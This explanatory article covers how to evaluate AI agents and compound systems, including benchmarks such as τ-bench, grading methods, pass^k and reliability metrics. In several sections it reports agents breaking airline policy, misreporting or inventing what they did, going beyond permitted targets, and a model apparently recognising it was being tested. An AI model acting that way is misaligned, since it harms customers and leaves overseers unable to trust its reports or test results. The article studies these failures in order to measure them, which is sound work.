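# Evaluating compound AI systems and agents when no single metric captures their quality

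## What changes when the thing evaluated is a system that acts

Evaluating an AI system means running it on test tasks and turning the results into a score or a verdict. For years, these tests consisted of questions for a language model, a program that predicts text, and ended once it had answered. Many products now put such a model inside a larger system that searches documents, runs code or changes records in a company's database. A wrong answer on a test harms nobody, but one of these systems can cancel someone's flight by mistake. People disagree about whether one number can still describe the quality of such a system.

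### Scoring a model that answers

The classical method starts from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Each item has one input and one reference answer. The model produces one output, a script gives it 1 point if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and the evaluator averages the points over all n items:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is the score on item i. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes the same habit: evaluators often report a single accuracy figure, the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark.

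A model can take a multiple-choice test without writing anything. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the usual shortcut on MMLU, a large exam of academic and professional knowledge. The evaluator looks at the probability the model assigns to each answer letter and counts the most likely letter as the model's answer. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

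The method had problems even then. NIST points out that one accuracy figure can measure either how well the model does on the specific items tested or how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. Each measurement needs its own error bars. Still, it was clear that the score described the model.

### Compound systems and agents

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, external tools, and retrievers, which fetch relevant documents. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues introduced the term in February 2024 in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of the subject, also traces the name to that post.

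Developers build such systems because engineering around a model can be quicker and cheaper than training a better one. Zaharia and colleagues imagine a model that solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many programs from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. A model's knowledge is also limited to its training data, so more recent information has to come from outside the model.

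One of their examples is Google's report that its Gemini model scored 90.04% on MMLU, ahead of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google got this score with a procedure that sampled 32 chains of reasoning from Gemini and returned the top answer if enough of them agreed. With the simpler prompt used for GPT-4, which contains five worked examples, Gemini scored 83.7%, so it led GPT-4 only with the sampling procedure. Chen and colleagues write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L stands for the language models, C for the other components and D for the design that connects them. Gemini's two scores differ because D changed while L stayed the same.

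Either ordinary program code or a model can determine what a compound system does next. A help-desk program that always searches the manual once and then writes a reply is a compound system with a fixed sequence of steps. If a language model chooses the next action, often over many steps, the system is an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a system that works in a loop, observing its surroundings, keeping track of where it is, acting, and adapting to the results. A script that does the same thing regardless of the results falls outside this definition.

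The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up the scaffold, which many authors call a "harness". *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as the part of the system that determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the attempt ends. An agent is then one model combined with one scaffold.

### A booking that the agent must not cancel

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle customer chats, such as an airline's, and later leaderboards reuse it. Its airline part consists of 50 tasks, a written policy, and 13 tools for reading and changing a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent never sees.

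*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the cancellation rules. Anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers may always cancel, while economy passengers may cancel only if they bought travel insurance and its condition applies. The cancellation tool checks none of these rules, so the agent has to check them.

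Suppose a customer who booked an economy seat five days ago without insurance wants to cancel because her plans have changed. The agent asks for her user ID, reservation number and reason for cancelling. It calls a lookup tool, and the record confirms the fare, the date and the missing insurance. The policy doesn't allow her to cancel. The customer objects, and perhaps adds that somebody on the phone promised her a refund. The model can keep refusing, or it can call the cancellation tool, which will cancel the booking because the software doesn't block cancellations that break the policy.

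The environment is everything the agent acts on during the test, here the database and the simulated customer. A run is one attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the full record of that attempt, including every message, tool call, result and change. The grader is whatever turns a run into a verdict or score, which can be a script, a language model or a person. In τ-bench, the grader is a script that compares the final database with the one the task's writers marked as correct and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. For this customer, the correct database is the one in which her booking still stands.

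An agent's last message is a poor basis for grading it. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says "Your flight has been booked", where success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

An old-style test could also cover the cancellation rule with a single question: may an economy passenger without insurance cancel after five days? A model could answer "no" every time and still cancel the booking ten messages into a conversation with an insistent customer.

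Terminology varies. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript", while other authors write "rollout" or "episode". "Harness" can mean a scaffold, but an "evaluation harness" is the software that administers the test.

### What the average took for granted

A plain average over a dataset depends on several assumptions that did little harm as long as models answered questions. Agents break them.

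- There is one right answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe in *τ²-Bench*, because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.
- The work takes one step. An agent acts many times, each time on the results of its earlier actions, so a misread booking at the start can spoil everything after it.
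- Nothing changes except the answer sheet. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card.
- Testing costs next to nothing. The 21,730 runs of Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, or nearly $2 each, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the bill for one agent on one benchmark as high as $2,829.
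- The result repeats. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an agent solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks on one pass and 13 on the next, with nothing changed in between.
- The score belongs to the model alone. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 38.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in one scaffold and 50.7% in another.

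In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticize the still-standard practice of reporting one score per model and benchmark and attributing it to the model. They collect cases in which the scaffold seems to matter more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models spanned only 4.9 points when the models shared a scaffold. One of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often changes scores at least as much as the choice of model.

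An agent's score can change between runs even when nothing about the system has changed, and many published gaps are based on a single run of each combination of model and scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models with three coding scaffolds and, as a control, repeated tests with the scaffold unchanged. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a test with the same scaffold. Some pairings of model and scaffold showed large effects, but in opposite directions. The OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below both of the others with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another model.

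Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of scaffolds. Liu and Han compared three that programmers already use for coding. Some of the biggest gaps that Zhang and colleagues cite, such as a fall from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, are between a specialised coding scaffold and a general-purpose one. A scaffold poorly suited to the task can be expected to lower the score a lot. Neither result supports treating a score as a property of the model alone, since even in Liu and Han's data the better scaffold depends on the model.

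Agent benchmarks rank complete systems more dependably than they rank the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used data from 22 benchmarks to estimate how well rankings would hold up under fresh test conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994 when the tasks varied. Rankings of the underlying models, which should also hold up when the scaffold changes, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. This makes it hard to tell which laboratory has the best model, but it is much less of a problem for the airline, which can test the complete system it will use for its chat.

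### Three agents for one airline

In an invented example, the airline is choosing among three agents using 100 test tasks. Agent A has the same chance of success on every task. Agents B and C each succeed every time on certain tasks and fail every time on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | probability 0.8 on each of the 100 tasks | always on 80 tasks, never on 20 | always on 70 tasks, never on 30 |
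| Expected accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Cost per run | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.05 |
| Policy violations | minor, in 2% of runs | grave, in 0.5% of runs | none |

A violation might be minor, such as changing a seat without the confirmation that the policy requires, or serious, such as cancelling a stranger's booking.

By the classical average, A and B tie and C comes last. But A and B would rarely tie in a single pass through the tasks, because B would score exactly 80 each time, while A's total would vary by luck with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 tasks.

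A customer whose request fails with A may well succeed by asking again. Asking again never helps with B, though the airline could find out which requests B cannot handle and pass those to its staff. If real requests resembled the test, handling a million of them with A would cost $100,000 and cause about 20,000 minor rule violations. B would cost $400,000 and cause about 5,000 serious ones. C would cost $50,000 and break no rules, but it would mishandle 300,000 requests, compared with 200,000 for A or B.

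El Filali and Bedar remark that the definition of "good" has fragmented for compound systems and agents. A and B have the same accuracy, so the airline has to choose which definition of "good" to use in deciding between them.

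## What counts as success: the answer, the end state, the procedure and the side effects

The example in which A and B tied at 80% took for granted which runs had succeeded. In the case of the customer who wants to cancel her uninsured economy booking, "success" can mean at least four things.

- The answer is right: the agent's final message tells her, correctly, that she cannot cancel and why.
- The end state is right: the environment finishes in the gold state, the one that the benchmark counts as correct. Here that means her booking still stands.
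- The procedure is right: the agent's steps followed the airline's rules, for instance by opening the booking record before deciding.
- The side effects are acceptable: the run harmed nothing else, such as another passenger's booking or an outside company's website.

Any two of these can disagree about the same run, as four invented runs show.

| What the agent does | Answer | End state | Procedure | Side effects |
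|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the record, leaves the booking alone, then tells her it is cancelled | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Refuses correctly without ever opening the record | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Cancels the booking, then tells her that the policy forbids cancelling | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Checks the record and refuses, but overloads a partner airline's website while searching for alternatives | pass | pass | pass | fail |

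The last run breaks no rule because the airline never wrote one about searches. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a real run in which an agent made the forbidden cancellation.

### Grading the records left behind

Benchmarks for this kind of work usually grade the end state, which a script can check. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a test environment developed at Microsoft, and 507 business tasks that run in it. The tasks come from five fictional companies: a shop, a travel firm, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consultancy. The agent has to get missing details from a simulated user, follow a policy of up to 3,684 words and change the right records.

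After each run, a script compares the database with the gold state, field by field. The verdict is a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each check cᵢ is 1 or 0. One wrong value, missing record or extra change makes V zero. The agent may take any route to the gold state.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, with 20 runs per task. Claude Opus 5 came first, with 66.5% of its runs correct. It solved 241 tasks in every run and never solved 106 others.

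They also asked how many failures a laxer grader would have missed. They pooled 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed. In 80.88% of the failed runs, the agent had changed some record and then ended the conversation cleanly. In 67.24% of the failed runs, or 53,697, the last tool response also contained no error, so the run looked finished. Only 41,827 runs succeeded, so at least 56% of the runs that looked finished were wrong (53,697 out of 53,697 + 41,827). That share would presumably be lower for the best models, since the pool's overall success rate was 34%.

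Wrong values in a record appeared in 78% of the failures. In 43%, the agent had left changes the task did not call for, so comparing the whole database also catches some side effects. In one failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for write access after a promotion. The tool returned an error because he already had some access. The agent told him that he qualified, but never recovered from the error.

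ThinkingBox excludes any check that depends on the sequence of tool calls, so it doesn't grade procedure. It grades the answer, meaning the agent's final message, in only 30 tasks. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right change passes even if it then misreports it. Li and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would have required a model judge on every task, and they did not want a judge's inconsistency to affect the verdict.

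### Rules broken on the way to a correct result

An agent can reach the correct end state by luck. Suppose a customer says she booked this morning, which would entitle her to cancel, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If she told the truth, the database ends up correct. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call this a near-miss and measure how often it happens in the airline part of a corrected version of τ²-bench.

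In one method, a language model turns the written policy into guards, one for each tool that changes records. Each guard is a small program that checks whether the policy allows a change. After a run, the evaluators replay the guard for each change the agent made. Whenever the guard needs a fact, such as the booking date, they search the earlier part of the trajectory for a lookup that would have revealed it. If they find none, the agent acted without knowing whether the policy allowed the change.

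Six models attempted 50 tasks, four times each. In 8% to 17% of the runs that changed any records, the agent reached the gold state but skipped a required check. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was still available before moving a passenger onto it. Models that openly broke more rules did not have clearly more of these near-misses, so one rate is a poor guide to the other.

A later audit in *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual changes instead of runs. In an ordinary agent's passing runs, 25.4% of changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks lacked a required lookup. These figures have a different denominator from Rabinovich and colleagues' figures and do not contradict them.

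How much a skipped check matters depends on how often customers' claims are wrong. If 2% of customers who say they booked today are mistaken, an agent that never checks the booking date will break the rule for that 2%, and for many more once customers learn that it doesn't check.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define success much more broadly. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge the trajectories. A successful run still counted only if it also met six conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, describe the policy accurately, report its own actions accurately, quote data that matched the records, respect the customer's wishes and answer her questions.

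Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one condition. Counting only the successes that met every condition, GPT-5's success rate in retail fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral's from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral behind Kimi. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common failure was taking a disallowed action, while Mistral's was misreporting data, including inventing flight details.

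These percentages are so much higher than Rabinovich and colleagues' partly because the test is stricter. An agent fails if it misquotes a rule or leaves a question unanswered. The three researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them. This suggests that few of the flags were wrong, but checking only flagged successes can't show how many violations the judge missed. The benchmark is also partly responsible. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists τ-bench airline tasks whose expected answer breaks the stated policy, so an agent can pass them only by breaking it too.

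The conditions also treat every violation alike. Suppose the airline applied such a rule to its candidates, and violations were equally common in successful and failed runs. A's success rate would drop from 80% to 80% × 0.98 = 78.4%, and B's from 80% to 80% × 0.995 = 79.6%. B would score higher even though its violations are the grave ones. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk.

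An agent can obey the rules and still fail the task. An agent that refused every request, for example, would break very few rules. In a small diagnostic in *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026), 28 of 44 runs contained no attempt at a forbidden action, but only 10 of those 28 completed the task.

Checking steps one at a time can also miss violations, so the grader has to look at the whole trajectory. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a workflow can pass every individual check and still break its policy. If an agent may refund a customer up to $100 without approval, three $80 refunds to that customer each pass, although together they exceed the limit.

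Sometimes an agent breaks a rule because it lacks the information needed to detect the violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes tests in which the facts that determined whether an action was allowed were hidden from the agent. Each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. The fault is in the system around the model, so a better model would probably not fix it.

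### Grading rules without prescribing a route

One objection to grading the procedure is that it can penalize valid alternatives. Two competent clerks can handle the same request differently, and a grader that compares every run with one reference sequence would fail one of them. It would also take points from an agent that found a shorter way than the benchmark's writers did.

The usual reply is that a rule restricts the route without dictating it. "Open the record before cancelling" and "never cancel an uninsured economy seat after 24 hours because plans changed" leave the agent free to choose its other steps. The rubric in *CAST* (2026) flags skipped prerequisites and forbidden actions, but not a poor choice of tool. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, which likewise extracts rules from an agent's own instructions and checks the whole trajectory against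 them. Rabinovich and colleagues accept any lookup that yields the needed fact. For example, an agent can learn that a booking is in business class from the booking record, a dedicated cabin lookup or a list of all the customer's bookings.

The reply works only if the grader accounts for all the equivalent lookups, which is difficult. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write code to search for these lookups, and one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. The human found near-misses in 7% of runs. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human's labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% to 20% of runs. Well over half of those flags were false because the code missed lookups the agent had made, so the objection holds for graders like this one.

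An evaluator who still distrusts procedural grading could add test cases in which customers lie about when they booked. An agent that cancels without checking the booking date would then leave the wrong end state, and comparing end states would catch the error. But this approach needs a separate lie for every check an agent might skip, whereas a rule requiring the lookup covers both honest and dishonest customers.

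### Several acceptable results, and partly correct ones

Rules can serve as a standard only if people agree on what they permit. *Soteria* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which a customer asked to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. It never checked, as required, that the customer had not already flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the bookings were supposed to end up cancelled, but *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a violation. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, lost a point for its loophole even though the customer was better off.

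*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds that the policy supports more than one defensible outcome in seven of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. The next version, τ³-bench, changes the customers' instructions or the expected actions in all seven but leaves the policy as it was. For two tasks governed by the same clause, the agent must now use a workaround to pass one and refuse it to pass the other, so a sensible agent could fail either.

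ThinkingBox avoids this problem by giving each task a single gold state, and its reviewers revised or dropped any case in which the policy supported conflicting outcomes. This makes the verdicts clearer but leaves out a kind of request that real help desks have to handle. A benchmark that kept such cases would need several gold states for each, or a set of conditions that any acceptable state must meet. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks where a written condition accepted a legitimate alternative but the database comparison rejected it, so evaluators who combine the two methods must also decide which takes precedence.

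Partial credit raises a different problem, since here the result is not fully acceptable to anyone. Instead of multiplying the checks, an evaluator can average them:

partial score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m

The definition of success can greatly change how well a system scores. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, cite TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 had to plan trips under many constraints. Only 0.6% of its plans met every constraint, though it met individual constraints far more often.

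Averaging the results of a task's checks makes sense when the parts are useful separately. For example, a traveller can keep a good hotel choice and replace a bad restaurant. An average makes much less sense when one mistake spoils the rest. An agent that changes a flight correctly but charges somebody else's card may pass four checks out of five, and a score of 0.8 would be misleadingly high. Averages are still useful for finding where an agent goes wrong, and they can show progress on tasks that no system yet completes.

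### Knowing when not to act

The correct outcome for the customer with the uninsured seat is an unchanged booking. Many benchmarks have few tasks like this or score them crudely. Kapoor and colleagues found that benchmarks can give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks personal data.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to measure whether agents stop when they should. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as missing information or a broken tool, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing earns zero, and choosing at random whether to act cannot get above 25%.

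Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Within each model, solving the first task of a pair barely predicted whether the model would abstain in the second. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

Even on this carefully built measure, two models can score almost the same while making different errors. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini, but Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and abstained correctly 65.4% of the time, while Opus acted correctly 76.5% of the time and abstained correctly 79.0% of the time. An airline worried about wrongful cancellations would prefer Opus, while one whose staff can easily undo mistakes might prefer Gemini.

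Liu and colleagues count only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstaining. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it held back without saying so, which leaves the user waiting for an action that will never happen. Giving partial credit for these silent halts barely changed the ranking of the models. In another 19.7%, the agent went ahead. In the remaining failures, 2.6% of these runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, like the third run in the table above. In one task, seven of the models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

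### What the agent says about its own work

People who delegate a task usually read the agent's report rather than the trajectory, so the report's accuracy matters even when the end state is right. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action once the customer had confirmed it and then never made the tool call. A grader can catch this by comparing each claim in the report with the trajectory.

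Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose an agent has to move a family of four to a later flight, and the booking tool returns an error for one of them. The agent then reports the three new seats and leaves out the fourth passenger. Every sentence in that report can be true. To notice the omission, the grader has to work out from the trajectory what the user needed to know, then check whether the report includes it.

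### Harm to outsiders

Comparing databases reveals side effects only in the databases the evaluator thought to compare. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent's hacking skills on a simulated company, but a configuration mistake leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent might then break into a real company's system while pursuing its task.

A grader that checked only whether the agent solved the exercise could pass such a run. The real company's system is not part of the intended environment, so no gold state describes it. Evaluators can guard against this by stating in advance what the agent may access or change and recording every action outside those limits, whether or not it completes the task.

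OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced an evaluation that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI found that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

A model that never misbehaves in a test may still misbehave in real work if it can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, ran its own tests on Astra and found that the model often showed awareness of being tested. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

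## Reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of failure

Once the airline has settled what counts as success, it still needs to know what an agent will do when it gets the same request again, perhaps reworded or while the booking system keeps timing out, and how much damage its failures will do. Agents A and B both succeed in 80% of runs, but they differ in almost all of these respects.

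### One success in four, or four out of four

The simplest test is repetition, and two measures summarise its results. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. pass^k, read aloud as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the benchmark score is the average over the tasks. With four runs per task, A's pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998 and its pass^4 is 0.8⁴ = 0.41. B and C do the same thing every time, so repetition changes nothing for them.

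| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Agent A ranks first on pass@4 and last on pass^4. Agent C has the lowest accuracy, but it overtakes A on pass^k at k = 2, where A's score falls to 0.8² = 0.64.

Pass@k, the older measure, comes from code generation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, credit it to a 2021 paper on models trained on code. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k with τ-bench in 2024, for jobs such as customer service in which the agent has to succeed every time.

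pass@k is the right measure when something can check the result and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer with good unit tests can run an agent ten times, throw away nine broken programs and keep the one that works. The airline can't do this in a live chat. No test tells the software that a cancellation was wrong, and by the time anybody notices, someone else may have bought the seat.

pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts, though it is easy to read too much into it. A passenger who gets one attempt cares about the plain success rate, which is 80% for both A and B. pass^4 adds information about where the failures fall. If four passengers bring the same request, A treats all four correctly 41% of the time, and nearly all the rest of the time it serves some of them correctly and others not. B treats the four alike. The choice of k is also arbitrary. At k = 20, A's pass^k is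 about 1%, so any agent with a little randomness on every task will look hopeless if the evaluator picks a large enough k.

To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. Yao and colleagues give these unbiased estimates for one task:

pass^k = choose(c, k) / choose(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. An agent with 8 successes in 10 runs gets a pass^4 of 70/210, or 0.33. The obvious shortcut, (8/10)⁴, gives 0.41, and on average it comes out too high.

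Real agents fall somewhere between having the same chance of success on every task and always getting the same result on a given task. In the first τ-bench tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always repeated its result. So GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only some of the time. ThinkingBox's 20 repetitions per task showed the same mixture for much newer models.

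An agent's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same test five times on a coding agent built on the model GLM-5.1. The agent's quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 test cases decided by a formal check, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found large swings on one expense-reimbursement task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A single run of each model could therefore have ranked either one higher on that task.

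### How many runs it takes to tell two agents apart

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies by chance. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times with each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of the next word is. The same agent's best and worst scores across the ten attempts at the benchmark differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

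Agent runs varied even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token (a word or piece of a word). Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers group requests cause tiny differences, which can grow because an agent builds on its own earlier words. In one pair of runs at this setting, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

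If σ is the standard deviation between sweeps and δ is the true gap between two agents, a standard formula gives the number of sweeps each agent needs:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. With that σ, detecting a 5-point gap takes 2 sweeps per agent, a 2-point gap takes 9, and a 1-point gap takes 36. An improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single sweep may therefore be due to chance.

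Methods for producing agents are even harder to evaluate reliably. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines "agent evolution", in which software repeatedly revises an agent's scaffold. Across nine papers on such methods, the middle half of the reported gains ran from 1.2 to 6.6 points, with a median of 3.4. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, confirming the median gain would take 23 independent runs of each method, and confirming a gain of 1.2 points would take 181. On SpreadsheetBench, the same two gains would take 5 and 33 runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a 2018 paper that found the same problem with reported improvements in deep reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error.

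More sweeps only settle how an agent does on these particular tasks. The airline wants to know about the requests that its customers will bring, and for that the number of tasks matters too. Suppose one sweep of the 100 tasks gives B 80 and C 70. Both agents would get the same scores on every further sweep, so on these tasks B is better by exactly 10 points. If the tasks are a random sample of customers' requests, however, the standard error of the gap is

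√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.061

The 95% confidence interval is then 10 ± 1.96 × 6.1 points, or −2 to 22. This includes zero, so C could be just as good. The airline would need about 290 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap this way.

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. Comparing the agents task by task is more precise. If B solves all 70 of the tasks that C solves and ten more, the difference between them is 1 on ten tasks and 0 on the other ninety. The standard error of the average difference is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, and the interval narrows to 4 to 16 points.

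All the uncertainty about A's success rate comes from variation between runs. One sweep estimates the rate to within about 8 points either way, and nine sweeps narrow that to 3. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore run some repetitions to find out which kind of agent it is, then use the rest of the budget on more repetitions for an agent like A or on new tasks for an agent like B.

### What safety engineers mean by reliability

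Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repetition as one part of reliability. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making, railways and process control assess whether a machine is dependable, and found four concerns that recur under different names.

- Consistency: does the system behave the same way under the same conditions? US regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically.
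- Robustness: does it cope when conditions get worse? Aircraft sensors have to pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
- Predictability: can anyone tell when it is likely to fail? Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures in advance.
- Safety: how bad are the failures? The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

"Safety" here means only that damage is limited when something goes wrong. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or whether a model has acceptable values.

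Engineers also formally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to agents yet, because people haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, no one can list the requests an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. They offer their measures as a working substitute, reasoning that software engineers also counted defects long before they had a theory of them.

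Rabanser and colleagues discuss the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy ruled this out. He bought a full-fare ticket to a funeral, and the airline refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues believe that testing predictability would have exposed the chatbot's overconfidence in a wrong answer. This is plausible, but they made the diagnosis after the event.

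### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues break the four dimensions into twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How they compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
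| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with injected errors divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | the same ratio with renamed fields and reformatted data |
| | Prompt | the same ratio with reworded instructions |
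| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | share of runs without a violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the runs with a violation |

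Outcome consistency for A is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, the lowest possible score for an agent with 80% accuracy. B scores 1 because it either always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) on each task, and both cases contribute 1. C also scores 1. A real test would overestimate A's score on average, because p is estimated from a few runs. A's measured score would average 0.49 with five runs per task and 0.57 with three. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs per task are therefore not comparable.

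The researchers' preprint gave an incorrect version of this formula. That version assigned zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, as they explain on the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake.

Calibration and discrimination both concern the confidence that an agent reports. If A reports 80% confidence after every run, it is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of those runs succeed. But it doesn't discriminate, because it reports the same confidence for successes and failures, so the airline can't use that number to decide which chats a human should check. If B reports 100% on the 80 tasks it can do and 0% on the other 20, it is perfectly calibrated and also separates its successes from its failures. The airline could then send exactly the failed chats to its staff.

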